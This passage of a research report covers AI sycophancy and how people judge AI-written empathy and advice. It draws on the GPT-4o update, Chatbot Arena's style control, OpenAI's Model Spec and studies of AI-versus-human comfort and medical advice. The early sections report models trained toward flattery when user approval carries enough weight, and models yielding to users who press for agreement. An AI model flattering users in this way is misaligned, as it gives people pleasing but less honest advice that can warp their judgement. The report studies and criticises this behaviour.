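Training favours the candid reply when user approval has 20% of the weight and the flattering one when it has 40%. The switch happens at about 29%, where the main signal still has more than twice the weight of user approval.

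OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It reported no test that removed one change at a time, so we don't know how much the thumbs-up data contributed.

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good before release, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. None of the tests that OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. The company released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

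More users in the trial would probably not have helped. Cheng's participants also preferred the flattering adviser, so the more flattering version tends to win a test of which version people like better.

OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when users liked the new version. It also said it had not paid enough attention to how many people now ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

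### Public rankings and style control

Developers also compete for approval in public rankings. On the website Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, users type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site ranks the models from these votes using the formula above, except that each model has a single strength, β, instead of a score for each reply.

If voters like long answers, a wordy model will rank too high. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced "style control" to adjust for this, by adding a term to the formula:

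P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ·z))

Here z is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is how strongly voters reward that difference. For length, z is based on the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum, so an extra 20 tokens (words or word fragments) matter much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Headings, bold text and lists have similar terms. A statistical program estimates every β and γ together from the votes, and the site ranks the models by β alone.

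Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time, which corresponds to a total of 0.4 in the exponent. If A's longer answers contribute 0.5 to that total, β_A − β_B is −0.1, and B would win about 52% of the time if their answers had the same length and format.

The adjustment changed some models' rankings substantially. Grok-2-mini, a small model from xAI, fell from 6th to 18th. Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient about eight times that of lists, the next largest.

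Longer answers still had an advantage a year later. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), which describes a similar ranking, an answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other answer and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. People also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may associate a longer wait with more careful thought.

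Users also favored cheerful answers. When Arena had a model classify the tone of answers, very positive ones beat neutral ones in users' votes 64% of the time. Adjusting the ranking for tone, emojis and formatting lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and raised the more subdued Claude 3.7.

These adjustments are estimated from ordinary votes, and nobody randomly assigned the length or tone of the answers. Long answers may win partly because they contain more useful information, in which case style control penalises models for being helpful. Style control can also miss flattery. For example, Cheng's affirming and critical replies could have the same length, formatting and tone, and style control would then not distinguish between them.

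Developers can also tailor models to the tastes of Chatbot Arena's voters. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how some developers privately tested models on the site and published only selected scores. Some also had much more access to the site's data than others, which made this tailoring easier.

### What developers say they want

OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, included a rule against sycophancy before the GPT-4o update. In February 2025, according to The Decoder, the Spec called for models to be "a firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise". The update released two months later did the opposite, so a written rule is weak protection unless someone tests whether models follow it.

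The revision of 29 October 2026 organises OpenAI's Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

OpenAI's revised Model Spec drops most of the detailed guidance on style and lets style adapt to what people prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Models should still approach questions objectively by default. A user can ask for a one-sided answer, but a model shouldn't give one merely because the user seems to want one.

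This division makes sense given Cheng's experiment, where affirmation affected people's judgement a lot and tone hardly did. But it may be hard to maintain, because a model that adapts its style to each user may also change its content, as the financial adviser did.

The Spec also covers advice on personal conflicts. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that criticises models for seeking "immediate approval". If a user wants to send an angry email, the model can point out that they might regret it, but the user decides. Care includes considering the circumstances of everyone affected, which in a quarrel would include the person who isn't in the chat.

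Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI removed passages on kindness and love for humanity as if they were matters of style. In this report's terms, he thinks OpenAI has confused motivational empathy with warmth. He contrasts the Spec's rules with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which puts more emphasis on character and virtue.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully follow the new Model Spec. The company had measured how well its models followed an earlier version. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations, each with a note on what the Spec required. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as following the Spec.

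| Model | Replies that followed the Spec |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The improvement since GPT-4o is large, although Guo and Wolfe expected some of it because the Spec had changed since OpenAI trained the older models. GPT-5 Thinking scored highest, but it also graded the test, and its two-point lead over GPT-5.4 Thinking could easily be due to chance.

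These scores are weak evidence about flattery in particular. The test covers 225 requirements with fewer than three conversations each on average, and it gives every conversation equal weight, however serious the mistake. Its scenarios are also simple and everyday, so a model could pass them and still give in to a user who keeps pressing for agreement, as the models that Pulipaka and colleagues tested tended to do.

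## AI empathy that people rated higher but chose less often

People who received flattering advice liked the adviser and wanted to return to it, but people may not choose the source whose comforting words they rate higher. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let people choose between empathetic replies from a human and from OpenAI's GPT-4o. People chose the human 57% to 62% of the time but rated the AI's replies higher.

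### Choosing between two decks

Wenger and colleagues ran four studies with 691 people. In the first three, participants imagined themselves in a series of situations. In one, they go to tell their father how much they care about him and find that he has died in his sleep. After writing three words about how they felt, they chose between two decks of cards, marked "HUMAN" and "AI", and read a reply that really came from the source they chose.

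Five student research assistants wrote the human replies for the first two studies. The third study used better replies, some written by trained crisis responders and others that raters had found highly empathetic. In the fourth, people described six situations from their own lives and chose whether a human or the AI should reply to each. They later received replies to two of the situations, one for which they had chosen a human and one for which they had chosen the AI.

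| Study | People | Chose the human | AI's lead in ratings, on a seven-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined situations, online adults | 152 | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| Imagined situations, students | 196 | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| Imagined situations, students, better human replies | 195 | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| Own situations, online adults | 148 | 58.4% | 0.26 |

The ratings in the first row are for overall quality, and the rest are for empathy. The AI's lead was much smaller against the better human replies, so the large lead in the first two studies may be partly due to how those five students wrote.

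The preference for humans was also weak. If everyone in the second study had chosen at random in each of 20 rounds, with a 58% chance of picking the human deck, about 69% would have picked the human deck in most rounds and 18% the AI deck. The actual figures were 69% and 16%, so few people can have had a firm rule such as always choosing a human. Many may have been trying both decks, which carried no penalty. People differed more from one another when the problems were their own, and about a quarter chose the AI for most of their six situations. Frequent AI users did not tend to choose it more often, according to Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with Wenger and Cameron.

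People rated only the replies they had asked for, which is a problem if those who choose AI differ from the rest. Someone who likes chatbots may pick the AI deck more often and judge its replies more generously. Wenger and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing each person's ratings of AI replies with their ratings of human replies. But this comparison leaves out people who never chose the AI, including 13 of the 195 in the third study. People may also have saved the AI for situations that suited it.

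### When people don't get the partner they chose

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they wanted a human or an AI partner, then assigned them one at random. In two experiments, 944 people spent five minutes texting another participant or an AI about a recent emotional experience. The AI ran on GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. Human and AI partners had the same instructions to be supportive and empathetic.

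The table compares satisfaction with the conversation in the four groups. It sets the group that wanted an AI and got one at zero.

| | Talked to an AI | Talked to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Had chosen an AI | 0 | −1.22 |
| Had chosen a person | −0.78 | −1.30 |

People who had chosen an AI were 1.22 points more satisfied with an AI than with a person, compared with only 0.52 points among those who had chosen a person. For empathy and enjoyment, the AI had a detectable lead only among people who had chosen it. The paper's title is therefore slightly overstated, but people's attitudes clearly affected how they experienced the AI. An AI judge rated the AI's replies equally empathetic whether or not people had wanted to talk to it.

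In these experiments, unlike Wenger's, most people (63% to 70%) chose the AI. Shi, Fang and colleagues suggest that people may worry more about being judged in a live conversation than when they receive a single reply. People who chose the AI expected it to be much less judgemental than a person but slightly less emotionally supportive. So someone can choose an AI for comfort without thinking it is more empathetic than a person.

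The human alternative was also a stranger. In a separate study, Shi, Fang and colleagues asked 981 people whom they would talk to about personal matters, without specifying that the human would be a stranger. People could accept both options, and 82% accepted a human while 25% accepted an AI.

### How a conversation changes the next choice

After the five-minute conversations, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Shi, Fang and colleagues conclude that talking to an AI makes people more willing to choose it again.

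Judging by the group sizes, talking to a person seems to have changed preferences more. The share who wanted an AI rose only about 2 percentage points, from about 68%, among people assigned to the AI, but fell from about 62% to 45.5% among people assigned to a person. People in the second group had found their partners much less judgemental than they expected. Some of them might have changed their answer anyway, but the gap seems to come mainly from people who became more willing to talk to a human.

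The 981 people in the separate study then talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. This design gives better evidence of a shift towards AI.

| Topics | Change in share who would talk to an AI about personal matters | Change in share who would talk to a human |
|---|---|---|
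| Personal | +11.6 points | −10.3 |
| Free choice | +9.5 | −5.4 |
| Impersonal | −1.2 | −1.5 |

Mere familiarity with ChatGPT doesn't explain the shift, because people who used it for impersonal topics hardly changed. But the shift was in stated preferences, so we don't know whether people actually confided less in their friends.

### The same words with a different label

Wenger's participants knew who had written each reply, so their ratings combine the effect of the words with the effect of knowing the author. *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) separated these effects. Participants described a difficult situation and received a reply from a person or from Microsoft's Bing Chat. The researchers randomly labelled each reply as human or AI, regardless of who had written it.

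Messages from the AI made people feel more heard than messages from humans did. But people felt less heard when they learned that a message came from an AI, according to USC, the researchers' university.

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, tested how labeling a reply as human or AI affects people's response to it, in nine studies with 6,282 people. An AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written theirs. Those participants found the replies more empathetic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. They rated a reply lower if they suspected that the supposed human had used AI.

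In the first of these studies, the label effect was 0.34 standard deviations. If we picked one person from each group at random, the one whose reply was labeled human would give the higher rating about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025), a Stanford doctoral student's class project, repeated the study with 272 people and a newer model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The effect was 0.47 standard deviations, so the penalty hadn't disappeared by late 2025.

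The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* reports that the label made almost no difference when Rubin and colleagues had the AI focus on cognitive empathy, which means showing that it understood people's feelings. The label mattered more when the replies emphasised sharing people's feelings or caring about them. This makes sense if people think a machine can recognise sadness but can't feel it or care about someone who does.

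Rubin and colleagues also offered people a choice between an immediate AI reply and a later human one. Many chose to wait, and some were willing to wait days or weeks, according to BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025). Some chose to wait for a person who would read their story but not reply.

### Two experiments that found less of a penalty

*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments and concludes that there was little evidence of a penalty for AI labels. Participants rated advice to a friend whose relationship might be ending. People wrote half of the texts and GPT-4 wrote the other half.

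In the first experiment, Festor and colleagues analysed data from 641 people and found no significant effect of the label. But they had excluded 288 of the original 931 participants (31%) for failing to recall what they had been told about the author. If the three groups started out equal in size, they excluded about 14% of the people with an AI label, 30% of those with a human label and half of those with no label. The remaining groups may therefore have differed in ways that random assignment would normally prevent.

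In the second experiment, Festor and colleagues repeated the label on every page and added an icon. They analysed data from 500 people, and the label mattered more than in the first experiment.

| Rating, out of 5 | Gain from AI-written text | Loss from an AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.67 | Not significant |
| Affective empathy | None detectable | 0.33 |
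| Motivational empathy | 0.35 | Not significant |

Festor and colleagues counted only p-values below 0.01 as significant. The label effects on cognitive and motivational empathy had p-values of 0.04 and 0.012, so both would have been significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. The experiment is therefore better evidence for a small penalty than for no penalty.

AI advice can still score higher than human advice despite a small penalty. Based on the overall quality figures, we would expect correctly labelled AI advice to score about 3.9 and correctly labelled human advice about 3.6.

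The penalty may be larger when people judge comfort meant for themselves, because someone in distress may care more than an outside reader about who wrote the message. Yin's and Rubin's participants had described their own problems, while Festor's read advice for an imagined friend. In Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, outside readers also preferred AI replies, even when they knew who wrote each one and the human replies came from crisis responders. An AI label also made medical advice seem less empathetic in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, so the effect isn't limited to comfort.

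### A formula for sounding empathetic

One possible reason AI replies score so well when people judge only the words is that models have learned a formula people like. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) compared 3,265 replies by six models, including GPT-4o and others of its generation, with 1,290 by people. They divided the replies into ten "tactics", such as paraphrasing what someone said, validating their feelings and giving advice.

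The models usually began by paraphrasing and validating, sometimes added encouragement, and then moved on to advice or information. This invented reply to someone who didn't get a job follows the formula:

> You spent weeks preparing for that interview, and they turned you down without explanation. Anyone would feel deflated. You've shown determination. It might help to take a few days off before you apply again. Many people get several rejections before an offer.

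The full template fitted 83% to 90% of the AI replies used to develop it, and 60% to 83% of a separate set of AI replies. When it fitted a reply, it covered most of the text. Human replies varied more, although a short version of the template also fitted 61% of the human replies in the first study.

People also did things that the models rarely or never did. In the first study, 17% of human replies mentioned a similar experience of the writer's own, but no model's reply did. In the second, 68% of Reddit users' replies mentioned one. This could help explain why Festor's participants didn't rate AI advice higher on affective empathy, which the questionnaire described partly as having been in a similar situation. The models also seldom asked questions, so they often gave advice without learning more about the problem.

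A formula isn't necessarily bad. Counsellors also learn to paraphrase and validate, and someone who reads one reply can't tell that the next person got much the same. Wenger's participants read up to 20 replies and still rated the AI's higher on average, so people don't seem to tire of the formula that quickly. Someone who turns to the same chatbot every evening might tire of it, or stop believing that the validation means anything.

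### What competence means when someone needs comfort

When people want only comfort, their ratings of a reply come close to measuring competence, because a reply that makes someone feel less alone for ten minutes has achieved what that person wanted. The same isn't true of factual advice, since a tenant may like an answer that gives the wrong notice period.

Few AI replies offer only comfort, however. In Gueorguieva's second study, 55% to 81% of the replies, depending on the model, also gave advice, which can be bad even if kindly worded. Validation can be wrong too. One of the researchers' examples, "You're not overreacting", comforts people but is also a claim about how they are behaving. In Cheng's experiments, people who were told they had acted well in a quarrel liked the advice but became less willing to make amends.

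People may also want something that words alone can't provide. Those who chose to wait in Rubin's study expected a human to care more and to make them feel less lonely. An AI can write that it cares, but we have no good reason to think that current models care about anyone's welfare as a friend would. Someone can therefore sensibly rate the AI's reply higher and still choose the human. This isn't underreliance, because they haven't rejected a right answer. In the interview with Penn State, Cameron similarly says he might accept less skilful empathy from someone he knows well.

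People can still misjudge how much effort went into a reply. Wenger's participants thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the humans had, though a model can produce a long, attentive reply in seconds. They also found replies more empathetic when they seemed to take more effort, especially if a human had written them. Wenger and colleagues note that participants may have answered as if the AI were human, so it isn't clear that they thought it had tried harder.

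*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) shows that how well people receive AI-written words can depend on the false belief that a human wrote them. In the study, 492 students exchanged answers to get-to-know-you questions with a partner whose answers the researchers had prepared in advance. Some of these answers came from real students and others from Google's PaLM 2, a 2023 model that had invented six student characters. When the questions were personal and participants thought their partner was human, they felt closer to the invented characters than to the real students.

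This is probably because the characters revealed more about themselves, although everything they revealed was invented. Participants felt less close when they learned that their partner was an AI, though some closeness remained. If we judged these answers only by how people received them, we would count the deception as a success.

### Whether the comfort lasts

People who feel heard after reading a reply may not still feel better a week later. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports six studies, with 3,341 people, of support after minor upsets such as a rude remark. People worried less about being judged when the support came from an AI, and this in turn improved their well-being. But the researchers measured well-being immediately after the conversation, so they don't know how long the improvement lasted.

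Gueorguieva and colleagues cite longer-term evidence from a clinical trial, which suggested that a generative AI therapy chatbot can reduce symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders. That is much stronger evidence of benefit than a high empathy rating. But a therapy chatbot also guides people through treatment, so the result doesn't show that empathetic wording helps by itself, or that an ordinary chatbot would work as well.

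They also cite research linking chatbots with reduced loneliness, but Zhao mentions a survey in which people who talked to AI companions on the app Character.AI tended to have lower well-being. Unhappy people may be more likely to seek out a companion app, so the survey doesn't show that the app made them worse off.

Whether AI comfort helps also depends on what it replaces. Wenger told Penn State that it may be most valuable when no human is available. Someone upset at three in the morning may be choosing between a chatbot and nobody, and a formulaic reply could easily be better than none. But relying on such replies instead of calling a friend could do harm over time. The month-long study gives some reason to worry about this, because people who discussed personal matters with ChatGPT became less inclined to discuss them with a human. Shi, Fang and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could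 encourage people to contact someone they know when a conversation turns emotional, but they did not test whether people would do it.

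## Advice discounted because it came from a machine

People valued comforting words less when they thought an AI had written them. Long before chatbots existed, psychologists had found that people were reluctant to accept forecasts from machines in some studies but readily accepted them in others. In recent experiments, people judged the same medical advice less reliable when it was labeled as coming from an AI, yet about a third of Americans use chatbots for health questions.

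### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it outperforms the human alternative. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies of how it arises. In the first, 361 people used details from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. They chose whether their own forecasts or a statistical model's would determine their bonus. Before choosing, some saw how 15 of the model's forecasts had turned out, some saw how 15 of their own had, some saw both and some saw neither.

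People's forecasts were about 15% further off than the model's, but people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Those who had seen only the model's results rated their confidence in it at 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.0 among people who had seen no results. Seeing their own mistakes didn't detectably lower people's confidence in themselves.

It was reasonable to lose some confidence in the model, which was off by 23 percentile points on average, but it was a mistake to switch to a forecaster who was even further off.

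Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received an estimate of 163 pounds (he weighed 164), and could then change their guess. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

People moved their estimates 45% of the way toward the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from other people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and then saw advice of 163 would end up at 152 with the algorithm label and 149 with the human one.

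The two findings are compatible. As Logg and colleagues point out, people in Dietvorst's experiments who hadn't seen any results chose the algorithm more often than the human. Aversion appeared after people saw the algorithm make mistakes.

Neither team studied language models, and later research suggests that people's attitudes to AI depend heavily on the task. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI (0.21 standard deviations). MIT Sloan describes another analysis, of more than 160 studies, in which people preferred AI only when it seemed more capable than a human and the task didn't seem to need a personal approach.

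Medical advice often seems to need one. The human alternative is also stronger, because it is a doctor, whereas Logg's participants compared an algorithm with strangers.

### The same medical advice with three labels

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), by Moritz Reis, Florian Reis and Wilfried Kunde, reports two preregistered experiments on medical advice. The first had 1,050 participants from about 60 countries, and the second had 1,230 who were representative of the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity.

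All participants read the same four exchanges, about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. The researchers told each person that the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor working with an AI. The third label was true, because ChatGPT 3.5 had drafted the answers and a doctor had edited them, added information and checked their accuracy.

The table shows how much higher people rated the answers with the doctor label, in standard deviations.

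| Rating | Compared with the AI label, first experiment | Compared with the doctor-and-AI label, first experiment | Both comparisons, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.28 | 0.29 | At least 0.21 |
| Empathy | 0.27 | 0.26 | At least 0.21 |
| Ease of understanding | None detectable | None detectable | None detectable |
| Willingness to follow the advice | Not measured | Not measured | At least 0.31 |

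These effects are modest, and roughly the same size as the one Rubin and colleagues found for comforting replies.

More surprisingly, including a doctor in the label alongside AI did not detectably reduce the penalty, so readers seem to have thought that AI made the doctor's advice worse. The penalty applied only to reliability and empathy. If readers had simply disliked anything with an AI label, they would probably have rated the advice harder to understand too.

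At the end of the second experiment, participants could save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the answers. About 19% did so with the doctor label, about 19% with the AI label, and 23% with the combined label. The differences could easily be due to chance. Saving a link shows curiosity more than reliance, but the result suggests that people who rate AI advice lower may still want to try it.

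Participants were also judging answers to other people's questions. Someone who has described their own symptoms to a chatbot might worry less that it has ignored their circumstances, or might be more cautious because their own health is at stake.

### Later experiments

Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, tested a similar idea by showing 1,502 Americans advice that supposedly came from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT.

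| Supposed source | Credibility of the advice, out of 5 | Whether the patient should follow it, out of 4 | Competence of the source, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human nurse | 3.53 | 3.36 | 5.60 |
| AI nurse | 3.13 | 3.20 | 4.82 |
| ChatGPT | 3.21 | 3.22 | 4.88 |

Participants rated the human nurse as clearly more competent than the AI nurse, but the gap was much smaller when they judged whether the patient should follow the advice. Describing the AI as a medical specialist didn't help. Participants who were more sceptical of conventional medicine tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent, so some people may trust a machine partly because it isn't a doctor.

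People also discount machine advice when medical qualifications aren't at issue. In *Me vs. the machine?* (2025), people rated ChatGPT's advice as less effective and less authentic when they knew its source than when they thought another online worker had written it, and they were less inclined to recommend following it.

Doctors who use AI can lose trust too. The 1,276 adults in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rated a doctor as less competent, trustworthy and empathic if the doctor used AI, even for administrative work.

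*Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (2026) found that the aversion to AI support for diagnosis disappeared when the doctor reached an independent judgement before looking at the AI's. People may fear that doctors will defer to the machine. The doctor's use of AI also affected trust more than it affected willingness to follow the doctor's advice.

### Whether a supportive style helps when the stakes are high

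If people hesitate to take advice from machines because they seem uncaring, a more supportive style might help. Su tested this with 227 Americans in a University of Washington thesis, *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice* (2026). Each participant read a conversation between a chatbot and a woman, then rated how likely they would be to follow the chatbot's advice in her place.

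The experiment had a 2 × 2 × 2 design, meaning that it varied three things with two versions of each:

- the chatbot's style, which was supportive or precise
- the risk, which was high or low
- the topic, which was a security alert or wearing a mask during an outbreak

In the high-risk security scenario, someone had tried to get into Anna's accounts and her password had leaked. In the low-risk one, Google had warned her about a general rise in such attacks. The precise chatbot gave a short list of steps, while the supportive one acknowledged her unease, asked what worried her most and offered further help.

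Su measured two kinds of trust on seven-point scales. Cognitive trust is confidence in the adviser's competence and reliability, while affective trust is feeling cared for and able to share concerns. The supportive style raised affective trust by 0.36 points. It may also have lowered cognitive trust by 0.26 points, though chance could explain that difference (p = 0.079).

The next table shows how many points higher people's willingness to follow the advice was for each extra point of trust.

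| Kind of trust | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | +0.46 | +0.73 |
| Affective | +0.29 | None detectable |

In the high-risk scenarios, the supportive style raised the kind of trust that didn't predict willingness, and Su found no detectable effect of style on willingness through either kind of trust. In the low-risk scenarios, the supportive style seems to have lowered willingness by about 0.2 points by making the chatbot seem less competent.

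This is some evidence that warmth doesn't overcome hesitation about serious decisions, but the experiment was a weak test. Average willingness to follow the advice was 5.6 out of 7, so there wasn't much hesitation to overcome. Su treats low willingness as a sign of algorithm aversion, but no participant saw the same advice from a human, so those who rejected it might have rejected it from a human too.

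The styles also differed less in tone and more in content than Su intended. People rated the supportive chatbot only 0.33 points more supportive than the precise one. In the security scenario, the supportive reply was more than four times as long as the precise one, and it asked Anna questions before giving any advice. Some readers may have found the supportive reply less competent because Anna needed to act quickly.

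The figures in the table are also correlations. People rated their trust and their willingness in the same short survey, so those who liked the advice may have rated both highly. Even so, the results fit those of Kadambi and colleagues, who found that sounding capable raised trust far more than sounding warm did.

### Why people use chatbots they only partly trust

Surveys show that the AI label doesn't stop people from using chatbots. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of American adults used chatbots in June 2026, compared with 33% who had ever used one in August 2024. The question changed from "Have you ever used" to "Do you ever use", but this probably doesn't explain the rise, because the newer wording should exclude people who tried a chatbot once and stopped.

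*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% of adults in the June survey used chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons. Of these users, 47% found the information extremely or very helpful and 48% found it somewhat helpful.

In an earlier Pew survey, from October 2025, 65% of people who got health information from doctors and other providers called it highly accurate, while most of those who got it from chatbots called it only somewhat accurate (Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues, 2026, *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*).

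In that survey, 22% of adults got health information from chatbots at least sometimes, and another 18% did so rarely. The 40% total is higher than the 34% in June, so the two surveys don't show that health use in particular grew. They used different questions, and neither shows how trust changed over time.

Chatbot use can still grow without much trust, because people may find a chatbot worth asking even if they think a doctor is better. In the June survey, 28% of adults used chatbots for health information because it was quick, and 22% because it cost little or nothing. As an invented example, suppose someone thinks a doctor would be right 90% of the time and a free chatbot 75%, and that seeing the doctor costs $100 in fees and lost time. They might still choose the chatbot if the extra 15 percentage points of accuracy were worth less than $100 to them.

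| Value of a right answer | Doctor | Free chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | 0.9 × 40 − 100 = −$64 | 0.75 × 40 = $30 |
| $2,000 | 0.9 × 2,000 − 100 = $1,700 | 0.75 × 2,000 = $1,500 |

This person would ask the chatbot about a minor problem and see the doctor about a serious one. If chatbots became easier to reach, the person would use them more without trusting them more. The example leaves out the harm a wrong answer could do, and including it would make the doctor more attractive for serious problems.

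People can also use a chatbot alongside a doctor. In the June survey, 22% used one to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis and 20% to understand lab results. Others may read an answer without acting on it, or check every answer elsewhere. In the experiments, people judge a machine's advice against a human's, but someone at home is often choosing between a chatbot and no advice at all.

Averages also hide large differences between people. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 60% of people who were more excited than concerned about AI used chatbots for health, compared with 21% of those who were more concerned. Some people therefore use chatbots for health even though they worry about AI.

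### When caution becomes underreliance

Someone who can't check an answer has good reason to consider where it came from. If doctors are right more often than chatbots, it is sensible to give a chatbot's advice less weight, even when that advice happens to be right. It is harder to justify doubting answers labeled as coming from a doctor and AI, because a doctor had checked them. That doubt would be justified only if using AI made doctors' advice worse, for instance because they stopped thinking for themselves.

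As models improve, the same caution leads people to reject more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Suppose an AI label makes people 10 percentage points less likely to accept any answer. If a model gives 1,000 answers and half are right, the label leads people to reject an extra 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones. If 95% are right, they reject an extra 95 right answers and 5 wrong ones.

*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) measured how often physicians distrusted correct answers and trusted wrong ones from two versions of o3, a 2025 OpenAI model. With the ordinary version, they distrusted 37 correct answers and trusted 67 wrong ones. With a version that worked as an agent, they distrusted 5 and trusted 49. So the same group can be both too suspicious and too trusting, and encouraging more or less trust in general would fix one problem but worsen the other.

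In one scenario in Landrum's experiment, people discounted correct advice. A patient had chest discomfort, but the details made a heart attack unlikely. Some participants read advice to seek emergency care, and others read advice to treat acid reflux, which the researchers classed as accurate but counterintuitive. When asked whether the patient should follow the advice, participants rated the reflux advice 0.41 points lower on the four-point scale. The AI labels lowered these ratings by only about 0.15 points across the two risk scenarios, and the drop for counterintuitive advice was about the same whether it was attributed to a nurse or an AI.

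Rejecting the reflux advice counts as underreliance because the advice was right, but it could still be a sensible decision. If missing a heart attack is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary trip to hospital, staying at home makes sense only if the advice is right more than 99.9% of the time. Ignoring sound advice about giving up smoking doesn't protect against any comparable harm, so an AI label is a much weaker reason to reject it.

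Landrum and colleagues suggest that correct but surprising advice may need more explanation. A chatbot that recommends treating reflux could say which details make a heart attack unlikely, and which symptoms would still mean the patient should go to hospital. The patient could then check those details against what they feel, whatever they think of chatbots.
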